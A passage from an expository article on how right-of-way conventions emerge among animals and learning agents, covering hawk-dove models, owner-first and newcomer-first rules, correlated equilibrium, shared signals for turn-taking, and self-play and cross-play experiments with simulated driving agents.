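The argument is much weaker for populations that start with a different mix of conventions. If the initial share of agents using owner-first were equally likely to be anything from zero to 100%, the same stake would lead to owner-first only about 52% of the time. A small bias can decide the outcome among new agents with no habits, but it would rarely overturn an established convention.

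Another explanation is that under newcomer-first, no animal would hold a territory long enough to breed. A newcomer that takes a territory becomes its owner, so it must yield to the next newcomer, which must yield in turn. John Maynard Smith called this an infinite regress in 1982, and the biologists Mike Mesterton-Gibbons and Tom Sherratt later modelled it. If half the winners in the contest were displaced before they got any use from the prize, winning would be worth 2 on average instead of 4, and the average payoff under newcomer-first would fall from 2 to 1.

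The argument depends on the prize being something an agent keeps. Once a car has passed through a narrow street, no later arrival can take that benefit away. A charging bay or a radio channel is more like a territory, because an agent that has to give it up too soon may gain nothing from winning it.

The spider *Oecobius civitas*, which lives in groups under rocks in Mexico, is the best-known animal that seems to follow the newcomer-first convention. J. W. Burgess reported in 1976 that a spider driven out of its hiding place may run into another spider's. The occupant leaves without fighting and looks for another refuge, where it may displace a third spider, and so on until much of the group has moved. This looks like a small-scale version of the infinite regress, except that it stops within seconds and every spider ends up with somewhere to hide.

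Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006), in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*, knew of only one other reported case, the goldeye, a freshwater fish observed in captivity. They also noted that the interpretation of the spider's behaviour was disputed.

In one model used to test the infinite regress, owners breed until another animal displaces them. Animals without a territory come across occupied territories while searching for vacant ones, and the loser of a fight may die. The value of a territory and the harm from fighting depend on how many animals are searching and how often they fight.

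Newcomer-first was stable whenever full respect for owners was, and sometimes when full respect wasn't, so the regress doesn't rule it out. But populations seldom evolved it. Kokko and colleagues drew 1,000 random sets of values for death rates, the danger of fighting and the rate of encounters, and started each population with everyone fighting. Owner-first evolved fully or partly in 592 cases, and in 398 the animals went on fighting. Newcomer-first evolved in only 10, where the death rate of owners, apart from fights, averaged 44 times that of animals searching for territory.

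Frequent fighting by challengers pushes the population towards owner-first, even if owners are no stronger than challengers. Many challengers die, so a survivor doesn't have to wait as long for a vacancy and has less reason to attack. An owner has no such alternative, and having fewer challengers makes its territory more secure and so more worth defending.

This explanation is better than the regress alone because it shows how a population could move from constant fighting to an owner-first convention. It probably doesn't apply to cars on a narrow street, where clashes don't reduce the number of cars waiting. It could partly apply to a charging station, where a newcomer that avoids a contest can wait for the next free bay.

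### When agents choose whom to meet

Foley and colleagues found the opposite in a model where agents choose their partners. In every round, each agent visits one other agent and plays a hawk-dove game with it. The host corresponds to the owner and the visitor to the newcomer. Each agent learns separately what to do as a host, what to do as a visitor and whom to visit.

The agents keep a numerical weight for every option. They choose among the options with probability

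(1 − ε) × (weight of the option / sum of the weights) + ε / (number of options),

where ε is the chance of picking at random. After a meeting, each relevant weight changes to

(1 − δ) × old weight + payoff,

where δ is the rate of forgetting and options that weren't chosen get a payoff of zero. This is known as Roth-Erev learning. The agents don't form beliefs about one another or observe what others earn. Visitors update their weights for whom to visit, but hosts don't, because a host can't control who comes.

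Setting a clash to 0 and passing first to 1 puts the street contest on the model's scale. Yielding to a hawk is then worth 0.43 and a standoff 0.57. Suppose that in the first round, in a population of 20 with δ and ε both at 0.01, a visitor presses on and its host, which has no other visitors, yields. The visitor's chance of pressing on at its next visit rises from 50% to 67%, and its chance of returning to the same host rises from about 5% to 10%. The host's chance of yielding to its next visitor rises from 50% to 59%.

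As a control, Foley and colleagues made the agents visit one another at random. With equal payoffs for hosts and visitors, the runs split evenly between owner-first and newcomer-first, as the game's symmetry would suggest. When agents could learn whom to visit, newcomer-first was by far the most common outcome across nearly the whole range of hawk-dove payoffs, including those of the street. The pattern was similar in populations of 20 to 2,000 agents.

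Newcomer-first wins because hosts that yield attract visitors. A host that happens to yield a little more often than others gives its visitors a high payoff, so they come back and learn to press on there. Their visits teach the host to keep yielding, and it becomes a hub with many aggressive visitors. When the hub visits others, it may find a host that yields, learn to press on as a visitor and return more often. It then follows the full newcomer-first rule, and the rest of the population soon learns it too. A host that presses on drives visitors away, so it has fewer chances to teach them to yield as newcomers.

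Random choices help complete this process. Without them, the population often stayed in a mixed state, with a few hubs following newcomer-first and visiting each other while the other agents pressed on. A small error rate let the hubs find one another and usually led to a single convention. Slower learning about whom to visit made newcomer-first less common, which supports the explanation. A strong enough payoff advantage for owner-first could still overcome the effect of partner choice.

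Almost every run reached some orderly arrangement within a million rounds, and none settled at the mixed equilibrium. This gives some support to the premise that agents can learn to act on a cue, but the design helped them a great deal. Each agent had separate weights for hosting and visiting from the start, so it didn't have to discover that the difference mattered.

The contrast with the territorial model comes largely from what an owner loses by yielding. In Foley and colleagues' model, a host that yields gets a lower payoff for that meeting but keeps its place or can easily find another. In Kokko and colleagues' territorial model, an owner that loses its territory stops breeding. A car that gives way on a narrow street only has to wait, so it is closer to the host in this respect. But cars mostly don't choose whom they meet there, so Foley and colleagues' model applies more directly to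 trading programs that pick their counterparties, or to cars that learn to avoid routes where others refuse to yield.

Foley and colleagues suggest that the same process may explain why customs that favour guests are so common among people. A host may give a visitor the best seat or the first helping, then receive the same treatment when the roles are reversed. The comparison is suggestive, but human hosts, unlike those in the model, can choose whom to invite and stop inviting guests who take too much.

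### When ownership stops being a convention

If newcomer-first is so easy to reach when little is at stake, something else must explain why ownership is common. Smead and Forber argue that owners usually have a lot at stake, which makes ownership common but means it is no longer a convention. They argue that it is a convention when stakes are low, but that it rarely evolves under those conditions.

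When the holder's stake on the street is below 1.5, either owner-first or newcomer-first can last, so owner-first is a convention if the population adopts it. Above 1.5, only owner-first can last, so it is not a convention.

The first half of the claim depends on partner choice. When agents meet at random, small stakes slightly favour the owner-first convention, and the territorial model often produced it even when contestants were equally strong. The claim that conventional ownership rarely evolves is therefore too strong in general, but it is more convincing for populations like those in Foley and colleagues' model, where agents lose little by yielding and seek out others that yield.

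Smead and Forber also argue that a conventional rule can have a nonconventional origin. Suppose cars first learn right of way on steep, narrow lanes, where reversing is so difficult that a is 2. They will learn owner-first because no other rule is stable. If they then move to flat streets where a is close to zero, newcomer-first would work there too, but owner-first will persist because everyone already follows it. An observer who saw only the flat streets would see no reason for the cars to follow one rule rather than the other. Engineers could do this deliberately by training agents where the owner's stake is high and then checking whether the rule survives when the stake is low.

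### Rules that evolve in simulated traffic

Drivers at a crossroads can use position as a cue, as well as arrival order. They can give way to whoever is on their right or to whoever is on their left, and neither rule has an obvious advantage.

Four kinds of driver competed in a computer simulation of such junctions. Some always stopped when they saw crossing traffic, some always drove on, some stopped only for traffic from the right and some only for traffic from the left. A driver scored 1 for crossing, 0 for stopping and −1 for a crash, and drivers copied others that had scored higher. In 256 runs, drivers that stopped only for the right and drivers that stopped only for the left never survived together. One of these two groups survived in 208 runs, and those runs were split almost equally between the two.

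Yet only eight runs ended with everyone following the same priority rule. In 214 runs, drivers that always pressed on survived by exploiting those that always stopped. A population can therefore contain a recognisable convention that not everyone follows. The priority rules also worked less well at busy junctions. A simple cue that settles meetings between two agents can fail when more arrive. If four cars arrive at once and each waits for the one on its right, nobody moves.

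Hodgson and Knudsen (2004), in *The Complex Evolution of a Simple Traffic Convention*, simulated the easier problem of choosing which side of the road to drive on. They found that habit, alongside more calculating behaviour, often helped the population converge on one side or stay there. An agent that tends to repeat its past behaviour is more predictable to others, which is useful even if habit sometimes makes it slow to respond.

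*Emergence of a Traffic Flow Convention in a Multi Agent Model* (Zanlungo, Arita and Rambaldi, 2008) describes the simulation most relevant to separately trained fleets. Agents travelled between random points on a 50 by 50 grid, and a small neural network chose each agent's moves based on its distance to the goal. The fastest agents were more likely to pass their networks on to the next generation, with small random changes. No convention emerged unless crowding slowed the agents down. When it did, they came to circulate around the congested centre, clockwise in some runs and anticlockwise in others, with equal probability.

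Zanlungo and colleagues then divided the population into four groups of 1,000 that used the same grid but couldn't pass networks to one another. When all nearby traffic slowed an agent equally, each group developed its own direction, which could differ from the others'. When oncoming traffic slowed it most and congestion was severe enough, all four groups adopted the same direction. With milder congestion, some runs still had no clear convention after 1,000 generations.

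Agents can therefore come to share a rule without exchanging information about how they make decisions, as long as the penalty for a mismatch is large enough. But these groups adapted to each other on the same grid from the first generation, and each benefited from matching the rest. Fleets that train in separate simulators wouldn't be penalized for a mismatch until they met on the street, and by then each might already have a firm convention of its own.

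## Shared signals and taking turns

Arrival order can't settle who goes first when two cars reach opposite ends of the narrow street at the same instant. Suppose both also run the same deterministic program, which always gives the same output for the same input, and each describes the scene relative to itself, as a narrow street ahead with another car at the far end. Both cars then have the same input and make the same move, so either both press on and average −3, or both yield and average 1. Remembering earlier meetings doesn't help until something different has happened to the two cars.

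Computer scientists call this problem symmetry breaking. Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen (2026), in *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination*, trace it to a 1980 proof by Dana Angluin that identical, anonymous processors can't solve it deterministically. They trained agents that shared a single program to play a game in which two players score only if they choose different actions. Agents without random numbers succeeded about half the time, no better than guessing. When each agent drew a random number at every step and all of them could see the draws, the program could treat the higher and lower numbers differently, and the agents succeeded every time.

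The agents in that game all receive the same reward, so none has a reason to lie about its number. On the street, the car with the higher number would get 4 and the other 0, so a car that could choose its number would always announce a high one. The draw therefore has to come from a source that neither car can manipulate. If the cars keep their numbers to themselves, they are randomising separately again, which gives an average payoff of 0.5 in equilibrium.

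Copies of the same model can also synchronize their moves. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) found that most paired copies of one small language model switched moves every round in a hawk-dove game, and that 88% of those pairs switched together. Two cars that did this would average a payoff of −1.

### Correlated equilibrium

A traffic light breaks the symmetry by showing green to one car and red to the other. In 1974 the game theorist Robert Aumann introduced the concept that explains why drivers would obey it even without a fine. Hart and Mas-Colell (2000), in *A Simple Adaptive Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, describe it as follows. Before the game, each player receives a private signal that has no effect on the payoffs, and the signals of different players may be related. A correlated equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium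 of the game with those signals added. Equivalently, it is a probability distribution over combinations of moves such that, for every player and every pair of moves j and k,

Σ (probability of the combination) × (payoff from k − payoff from j) ≤ 0,

where the sum runs over all combinations in which the signal tells that player to choose j. A player told to choose j therefore can't gain by choosing k, provided the others follow their own signals.

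On the street, a car that sees green expects the other to yield, so it gets 4 by pressing on and 1 by yielding. A car that sees red expects the other to press on, so it gets 0 by yielding and −3 by pressing on. Both cars therefore do best by obeying the signal. If each sees green half the time, both average 2.

The conditions also limit how often such a light can make both cars wait. Suppose it shows red to both cars in a share r of meetings and otherwise gives one of them, chosen at random, a green light. A car that sees red then expects the other to go with probability (1 − r)/(1 + r), and yielding is its best move as long as this probability is at least one half. The light therefore remains a correlated equilibrium up to r = 1/3. Above that, a car that sees red does better by going.

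The definition does not require the light to be fair. A light that favours northbound traffic nine times out of ten is also a correlated equilibrium, with an average payoff of 3.6 for northbound cars and 0.4 for southbound cars.

Owner-first is the special case in which arrival order replaces the traffic light. The car that arrived first goes, as if its light were green, and the other waits. The same two conditions apply as before. Foley and colleagues describe both owner-first and newcomer-first as correlated equilibria, with the roles of host and visitor as the signal. The mice that divided a maze according to which arm lit up had learned a very similar rule.

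In some games, private signals can also give the players a higher combined payoff than any Nash equilibrium. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) gives an example in which a shared random draw raises the combined payoff from 9.33 in the best Nash equilibrium to 10.5, without changing the rewards or letting the players communicate during the game. On the street, no signal can raise the average above 2, because the two cars can get at most 4 between them.

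Two cars that see the same signal can use it to take turns only if they already read it differently. Foley and colleagues give the example of a coin toss, where one player presses on if it lands heads and the other if it lands tails. Two identical programs that both take heads to mean "go" will clash on every heads and both wait on every tails. *Multi-Agent Coordination via Support-Preserving Distillation* (2026) proves that agents can use a public random number to make exactly opposite moves without exchanging messages, but the proof gives each agent its own way of reading the number. Without a designer to assign these readings, the agents have to learn them from experience.

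### Giving a meaning to an arbitrary signal

Cigler and Faltings (2014), in *Decentralized Anti-coordination Through Multi-agent Learning*, showed how identical programs can do this. They studied radios that share a channel. In the simplest version, two agents each choose whether to transmit or stay quiet. An agent that transmits alone gets 1, an agent that stays quiet gets 0, and if both transmit, both messages fail and each agent loses c. In this contest, a standoff, where both stay quiet, wastes the time slot but has no other penalty. As on the street, there are two efficient equilibria, each of which always favours the same agent, and one mixed equilibrium, which is fair but gives each agent an average of 0.

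Cigler and Faltings added what they call a "stupid" signal, a number that every agent can see and that has nothing to do with the game. A common clock would do, or the decimal part of a share price. Each agent keeps a table with one entry for every value of the signal. An entry either names a channel to transmit on or tells the agent to stay quiet. The agents fill in their tables as follows:

1. At the start, each agent enters a randomly chosen channel for every signal value.
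2. When a value comes up, the agent transmits on the channel entered for it. If the entry is "quiet", the agent listens to a randomly chosen channel instead.
3. If its transmission succeeds, the agent keeps the entry. If it collides with another, the agent changes the entry to "quiet" with probability p.
4. If an agent that was listening hears nothing, it enters that channel for the current value. If the channel is busy, it keeps "quiet".

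For example, two agents share one channel and use odd and even minutes as the signal. In the first even minute both transmit and collide, and each then backs off with probability p = 1/2. Half the time exactly one backs off. The other then transmits in every later even minute, while the first hears a busy channel and stays quiet. A quarter of the time neither backs off and they collide again. In the remaining quarter both back off, hear silence in the next even minute, and transmit again in the one after that. On average, they waste two and a half even minutes before settling.

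The same process runs separately for odd minutes. In half of cases, one agent wins the even minutes and the other wins the odd ones, so they take turns. In the other half, one agent holds the channel all the time. More signal values make this less likely. With ten values, the chance that one agent wins them all is 1 in 512.

Cigler and Faltings measured fairness with the Jain index, which is the square of the average share divided by the average squared share and equals 1 when all shares are equal. For N agents, C channels and K signal values, their rule gives

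CK / (CK + N − C).

With two agents and one channel, this is 0.5 if the signal has one value, 0.67 if it has two and 0.91 if it has ten. The signal needs many more values when many agents share each channel. With 64 agents, exceeding 0.9 takes more than 567 values if there is one channel and more than 9 if there are 32.

They proved that the agents reach an efficient correlated equilibrium, with exactly one agent on every channel for every signal value. For one channel and one signal value, the expected time to settle grows at most in proportion to log N / (p(1 − p)), where N is the number of agents, so doubling N adds only a fixed amount to the bound. The bound grows polynomially with the number of channels and signal values. More channels can nevertheless speed up settling. In simulations with 64 agents, it was fastest with 32 channels and slower with only one.

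The usual benchmark is ALOHA, a radio scheme from 1970 in which agents transmit at random. If 64 agents each transmit with probability 1/64, exactly one transmits in about 37% of slots, and the other slots are silent or lost to collisions. The figure stays near 37% in larger populations, approaching 1/e. Agents that have settled on a convention use every slot. Cigler and Faltings report that another team tried the method on real wireless devices, using the transmitted data itself as the signal, and got two to three times the throughput of ALOHA.

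The convention is fragile when agents lose their memory. In simulations with 32 agents and one channel, a restarted agent transmitted on every signal value, disrupting all of them. With 160 values, one restart somewhere in the population about every 310 rounds reduced throughput to that of random access. With 32 values, the population withstood restarts about ten times as frequent. Using more signal values divides the channel more fairly, but the convention takes longer to repair. Errors in reading the signal did less harm, and throughput dropped noticeably only when agents misread it about one time in ten.

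Newcomers also make the shares unequal. When agents joined a single channel one by one and started by trying to transmit on every signal value, the last quarter to arrive got about 4.5 times the throughput of the first quarter. When newcomers started cautiously, the last quarter got about a fifth as much as the first. A company that adds cars to a street with settled conventions could expect a similar problem, since the rule newcomers start with largely decides who benefits.

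Cigler and Faltings assume that agents are willing to follow the learning rule. An agent that never backs off would take every signal value, because the others give way after an average of two collisions if p is one half. On the street, such a car would clash about twice for each value and then get a payoff of 4 every time that value came up. The finished convention is stable, but agents can gain by being stubborn while it forms. Two companies choosing how stubborn to make their cars would face a similar conflict, since two fleets that never backed off would clash indefinitely.

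### Agents that discover the signal by themselves

The radios were given a table for the signal and instructions for filling it in. The learning agents in *Improved Cooperation by Exploiting a Common Signal* (Danassis, Erden and Faltings, 2021) had much less help. Up to 64 small neural networks shared a simulated fishery that they could exhaust by overfishing. Each network saw only its own previous effort and income, plus an arbitrary number from a repeating sequence. The researchers didn't reward the agents for using the number or tell them what it was for.

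Agents still developed rotas. In one run with four agents and four signal values, two agents fished on the first and third values and the other two on the second and fourth. Without the signal, all four fished at every step at about 40% effort. In a run with two agents and three values, one agent fished on the first value, the other fished on the second, and neither fished on the third, which may have given the fish time to recover.

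The signal raised the agents' combined income by 258% on average. Most of this gain came from scarce fisheries, where agents without a signal often wiped out the stock. Where fish were plentiful, the gain was less than 10%. The result also depended on the learning algorithm. With a different one, the researchers found no sustainable strategy, with or without the signal.

This is good evidence that agents can learn to act on a cue without being told what it means, which is the third premise of the argument for conventions without a controller. It is weaker evidence that separately trained agents would interpret the cue compatibly, because these agents learned together and adapted to one another's emerging habits. Agents from two different runs might well both treat the same signal values as their turn to go.

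### What general learning rules guarantee

Some learning rules lead to correlated equilibrium in any game with a finite number of players and moves, even if no one supplies a signal. *Calibrated Learning and Correlated Equilibrium* (Foster and Vohra, 1997) considers two players who meet repeatedly, forecast each other's moves and choose the best reply to their forecasts. If the forecasts are calibrated, meaning that, for example, an opponent presses on in 30% of the meetings where the forecast gave a 30% chance of this, then every pattern that average play approaches in the long run is a correlated equilibrium.

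Hart and Mas-Colell's regret matching rule needs no forecasts. An agent considers all the times it made the same move as last time and calculates how much higher its average payoff would have been if it had made another move. It then switches to that other move with a probability proportional to the difference, and otherwise repeats its last move. Suppose a car has pressed on in all ten of its meetings with another car, which pressed on in seven of them. The first car averaged −0.9 and would have averaged 0.3 by yielding, so its regret is 1.2. If the rule divides regrets by 10, the car has a 12% chance of yielding next time.

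If every player follows this rule, the observed frequencies of the combinations of moves converge to the set of correlated equilibria. The shared history acts as the signal. In *A Reinforcement Procedure Leading to Correlated Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell extended the approach to players who know only their own available moves and past payoffs, and don't know how many others are playing.

These theorems guarantee less than they appear to, because the set of correlated equilibria includes every Nash equilibrium, even the one in which cars randomise and clash a quarter of the time. It also includes worse patterns. Suppose a signal tells both cars to press on in a third of meetings, only the first car in another third, and only the second in the rest. A car told to press on faces even odds that the other will do the same, so it can't gain by yielding, and a car told to yield knows the other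 will press on. Both therefore obey, a third of their meetings end in a clash, and their average payoff is 0.33, less than they would get by randomising separately.

Average play can also converge to the set without settling at one point in it. Hart and Mas-Colell note that under their rule, average play either converges to a Nash equilibrium in which no one randomises or keeps leaving the set, however slightly, for ever. On the street, the first possibility means that the same car goes first every time. When Cigler and Faltings tested regret matching and another general method on the radio channels, both always ended this way. Some agents transmitted permanently and the rest were shut out, which was efficient but as unfair as an efficient outcome can be.

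### Memory as a signal

Two agents that meet repeatedly can use their history to take turns. If the car that went first at the last meeting yields at the next, one car goes at every meeting and each averages 2. Neither gains by breaking the rule, since a car that goes out of turn gets −3 instead of 0. The first meeting has no history to draw on, but once chance lets one car through, even if they clash first, the two have different histories and can begin alternating.

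*The evolution of cooperative turn-taking in animal conflict* (Franz, van der Post and colleagues, 2011) simulated how turn-taking might evolve. The simulated animals lived in groups of ten, differed in strength and met the same rivals repeatedly. Two inherited traits governed their behaviour. One determined whether winning made an animal more or less willing to fight the same rival next time, and the other determined how much evidence of being weaker it needed before giving up.

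Two strategies emerged. In one, winning made an animal more willing to fight and losing made it less willing, so each pair soon had a permanent winner. In the other, the effects were reversed, and the pair took turns taking the prize after a brief initial fight. Turn-taking evolved only when the prize was worth no more than about four times what each of two equally strong animals lost in a round of fighting. For more valuable prizes, dominance was the only stable outcome, because animals seeking dominance fought longer and beat the turn-takers too often.

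At low values, turn-taking and dominance-seeking were each stable once common. Turn-takers did well against each other but fought repeatedly with dominance-seekers, who wouldn't give up their position when their turn was over. Turn-taking was stable over a wider range of values when animals found it harder to tell which of them was stronger. By this reasoning, identical cars contesting a few seconds' delay should be good candidates for taking turns, if the same cars keep meeting. Franz and colleagues knew of no study that had looked for turn-taking over such resources in real animals, so their result shows only that it could evolve.

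Taking turns is harder to learn than such a simple rule suggests. In *The Coordination Gap*, Papadopoulos, Freire and colleagues (2026) had agents compete repeatedly for a single prize using Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-run value of each move. On a scale where perfect alternation scores 1, pairs of learners scored 0.32 and pairs that moved at random scored 0.49. The learners could see who had won the previous round, so they had the information they needed to alternate. They scored lower than the random pairs because their wins came in longer runs. This often didn't show up in ordinary measures of fairness, which are based on how many prizes each agent wins and not on the order of the wins.

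Papadopoulos and colleagues suggest that the learners couldn't connect giving way now with winning later, especially while the other agents' behaviour was also changing. The pairs trained for only 1,000 rounds, so longer training or a different method might improve the results. Papadopoulos and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Hawkins and Goldstone in which some human pairs came close to perfect alternation in a similar game, more often when each could see the other's approach before committing. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), language models sustained alternation over four rounds only 2.2% of the time.

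### Ownership, coin tosses and turns compared

All three kinds of rule avoid clashes and standoffs when both cars follow them correctly. They differ in how evenly they divide the prize and in what information the cars need.

| Rule | Average payoff | Division of the prize | What each car needs to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomising separately | 0.5 | Even in the long run | The payoffs |
| Owner-first | 2 | Depends on who tends to arrive first | Who arrived first |
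| Coin toss | 2 | Even in the long run | The result, and which result is its own |
| Taking turns | 2 | Even after every second meeting | Which car it is facing, and which of them went last |

Flipping a coin can let one car go first much more often than the other for some time. Over ten meetings, it gives a five-five split only about a quarter of the time, and in about a third of cases one car goes first at least seven times. Taking turns always gives each car five. Ownership can be far more lopsided than a coin, since a car that nearly always arrives second will nearly always wait.

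Turn-taking is also the easiest to disrupt if each car keeps its own count. If one car loses its place after a restart, both cars go at one meeting and both wait at the next, so they alternate between clashes and standoffs and average −1. Basing turns on which car got through last time avoids this, because both cars have the same record again once one of them gets through.

Arrival order has a great advantage for strangers on a narrow street, because both cars can see it on the spot. Taking turns would require the cars to recognise each other, or their companies to keep a joint record. A clock could serve as the shared signal, with northbound cars going first in even minutes and southbound cars in odd ones, and this would work even between cars that meet only once. But both cars would already need to have the same rule and clocks that agreed, and the rule would have to let a northbound car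 go if it arrived alone in an odd minute.

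## Right of way among agents trained by reinforcement learning

A driving program trained by reinforcement learning starts by moving more or less at random in a simulator. It gets a reward for reaching its destination and a penalty for hitting something, and the training algorithm gradually makes the moves that led to higher rewards more likely. If many such programs learn in the same simulator, they may come to follow a rule about who goes first on a narrow street, even though nobody programmed one, because they collide less and wait less when they follow it.

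The simplest learners keep a running estimate of what each move earns. Mashayekhi, Ajmeri and colleagues (2020), in *Prosocial Norm Emergence in Multiagent Systems*, used the update

new estimate = 0.8 × old estimate + 0.2 × latest reward,

which gives recent meetings the most weight. Suppose a car on the narrow street learns this way while the others press on in 30% of meetings. Pressing on earns it 1.9 on average and yielding earns 0.7, so it learns to press on. But the other cars are learning too. If they all draw the same lesson and the share that press on rises to 80%, pressing on averages −1.6 and yielding 0.2, and the lesson is now wrong. Each agent is trying to solve a problem that the others keep changing.

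This makes training less predictable, but it also has the benefit that in self-play, where an agent trains with copies of itself, the traffic becomes more competent as the agent does. *TerraZero* (2026) describes this as an automatic curriculum. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) compared self-play with training against fixed recordings of human drivers. Agents trained on the recordings had never practised with drivers who respond. They caused collisions in only 0.2 to 0.3% of tests with those recordings, but in 0.8 to 1.2% of tests with copies of themselves.

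### Early experiments

In Toshiharu Sugawara's narrow-road game, one of the first experiments on this question, learning agents developed conventions for passing each other, but the stability of those conventions depended on the payoffs. The street contest illustrates a possible reason. If the loss in a clash fell from 10 to 3, a newcomer would average 0.5 by pressing on against an owner that also pressed on, so it would stop yielding.

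Mashayekhi and colleagues simulated a crossroads. When two vehicles were about to enter the same square, each chose to go or stop. If both went, each lost 6. A vehicle that went while the other stopped gained 5. A vehicle that stopped lost an amount that grew with the time it had already waited, up to 6. Vehicles passed on what they had learned to new arrivals travelling in the same direction.

When traffic was equal on both roads, north-south vehicles learned to go and east-west vehicles learned to stop in 508 of 1,000 runs. The reverse happened in the other 492. Coin tosses would give a similar split, which confirms that learners can settle on either of two equally good rules by chance.

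When the north-south road carried 30% more traffic, it gained priority. Mashayekhi and colleagues then moved the heavier traffic to the east-west road, and priority switched within about 6,000 time steps, whereas the original rule took 25,000 to settle. The penalty for waiting probably explains the faster switch. After waiting six steps, a vehicle lost as much by stopping again as by colliding, so the first premise of the argument for conventions, that colliding is worse than yielding, no longer held for it. Long queues on the newly busy road would have produced many vehicles for which going was no worse than waiting, even if they collided.

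The rule also left vehicles on the quieter road waiting. In a further experiment, vehicles with priority learned to give way when the other vehicle had lost much more by waiting. The number of vehicles with the longest delay, six steps, fell from 650 to 425. Giving way like this requires each vehicle to know how much the other has lost, which is harder to perceive than which road the other is on.

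Pal, Philion and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Road Rules in Multi-Agent Driving Environments*, looked for first-come priority. Their cars all used one neural network and learned to reach their destinations quickly without colliding. At a junction copied from a real one, cars yielded to whichever had arrived first about 85% of the time, and this share rose during training.

The figure is weaker evidence for owner-first than it seems. Pal and colleagues counted a violation when a car arrived later than another but left earlier. A car that arrives first will usually leave first even if nobody defers to anyone, so the baseline for comparison should be above 50%. The junction also had traffic lights, which could have decided which car went first in some of the meetings. The cars were trained to maximize their combined reward, which removes much of the conflict over who waits.

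Pal and colleagues also found that poor sensors and crowded roads encouraged road rules. Cars kept to lanes more consistently when a quarter or half of their distance readings were missing at random, although training went badly when three quarters were missing. With perfect information, the cars drove aggressively. A shared rule is more useful to a driver that can't see well enough to improvise. The cars also obeyed traffic lights more often when there were more of them on the road. But these tests measured only lane-keeping and obedience to traffic lights, so they didn't show that noise or crowding made cars defer more to the first arrival.

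### When one agent becomes the hawk

Two agents can also learn to avoid each other without learning a rule that other agents could use. Reddi and Vinnicombe (2025), in *Deep Learning Agents Trained for Avoidance Behave Like Hawks and Doves*, trained two separate neural networks on a 64 by 64 grid. Each agent had to cross to the opposite side, and received a reward for arriving, a large penalty for a collision and a small penalty for every step. In one layout the agents started face to face, and in another their paths crossed at right angles.

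Although both layouts were symmetric, one agent, the hawk, always went straight. The other stepped aside when they met head on and waited when their paths crossed. The hawk was whichever agent happened to find the reward first. Once it had begun to refine its straight path, the other did best by yielding.

Each of these agents learned a fixed role, so Reddi and Vinnicombe's hawk had no reason to learn how to yield. Under owner-first, any car can take either role, depending on when it arrives.

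The difference matters as soon as agents change partners, because a solution that works perfectly within one pair doesn't help when its members meet agents from other pairs. Suppose one agent from each of many such pairs enters the narrow street, and half of these agents are permanent hawks and half permanent doves. If they meet at random, they average 0.5, the same as if they had no training and each pressed on half the time.

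Training every car with the same network makes this outcome much less likely. Two cars running the same network can reliably make opposite moves only by responding to a difference in what they observe, such as their positions or speeds. This is a reason to expect self-play with one shared network to produce agents that act on a cue, as the third premise requires.

### Large-scale driving self-play

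In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) built a simulator called Gigaflow and trained a shared network of this kind on 1.6 billion km of simulated driving. Copies of the network controlled all the cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians on each map, up to 150 in total. The researchers used no recordings of human drivers and scripted no scenarios.

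They did supply some road rules through the reward, which encouraged agents to stay centred and aligned with their lanes and penalized running red lights and stop signs. They varied the weight on each term from agent to agent, so some drove cautiously and others took more risks. Each agent could observe its own weights but not those of the others.

In many places the reward didn't specify who should go first, so the agents still had to work that out. They learned to take turns merging from two lanes into one, to get through junctions without signals and to clear occasional gridlocks. In one test, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes to merge into one. After 100 million steps of experience, counted across all agents, cars left their lanes and crashed. After a billion, they avoided collisions, but only those on the right got through. After 100 billion, all of them got through reliably.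 In another test, three streams of traffic had to merge without traffic lights, and cars managed it reliably only after a trillion steps.

When Cusumano-Towner and colleagues set every car to prioritize safety, the cars averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents. This is strong evidence that copies of one network can avoid clashes in dense traffic without a controller. It doesn't show which cue they use, because the researchers measured whether cars got through, not which one went first.

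Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026), in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, did measure it. They trained a smaller network in a similar way on a map of Tartu, Estonia, where they hope to use it on a real car, and gave no reward for yielding at the lines that mark a side road. They then set up 63 encounters at junctions and roundabouts in which a car on the main road and a car on a side road would collide if neither changed speed.

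There were no collisions, but the car on the main road yielded in 59% of encounters, even though the give-way line was on the side road. Hiding the lines from the cars changed the outcome of only one encounter. The cars had evidently learned a way of deciding who goes that didn't depend on the markings human drivers use. All the cars had the same reward settings in these tests, so a difference in caution can't explain who yielded. Other possible explanations include speed, distance and the shape of the junction, but Sisask and colleagues did not determine which of these mattered.

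Their training data are also relevant to the first premise. Each car's collision penalty had a random weight between 0 and 1. Cars with a weight below 0.1 were involved in 49% of collisions, although they would appear in only about 19% of randomly chosen pairs. The other car's weight made little difference. A car can't always avoid another that has little incentive to prevent a crash, so a convention needs both sides to have a strong one.

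All these agents were trained together. Even *SHRED* (2026), which gives vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists different rewards and ways of moving, trains them jointly. Joint training lets agents adjust to one another's behavior from the start, which agents from different companies can't do.

### Separate trainings and incompatible rules

The fourth premise is that agents interpret the cue the same way. Researchers test this with cross-play, in which agents from separate training runs interact for the first time. Self-play can't test it, because the cars are copies of one another and have all learned the same interpretation.

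In *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*, Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019) trained agents in simulated traffic. Ten agents moved around a grid, each seeing only its own goal and its immediate surroundings. An agent earned 1 for reaching a goal, then received a new goal, and lost 5 for hitting another agent. The researchers had to raise the collision penalty gradually over the first half of training. Otherwise, agents could get stuck never moving, which prevented collisions but also kept them from reaching their goals.

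The researchers repeated the whole training 20 times from scratch. The agents in each run did well with one another, but in some runs they kept to the left of the road and in the others they kept to the right. When the researchers put one agent among nine from a run with the opposite convention, its rewards fell. A developer who looked at only one of the runs would have seen no sign of this problem.

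Choosing a side of the road is easier than the contest because it is pure coordination. The crossroads experiment suggests that separately trained agents would also disagree about priority. About half of its runs gave priority to one road and the rest to the other, so two runs chosen at random would have opposite rules about half the time. On the narrow street, cars with opposite conventions average −1 when they meet.

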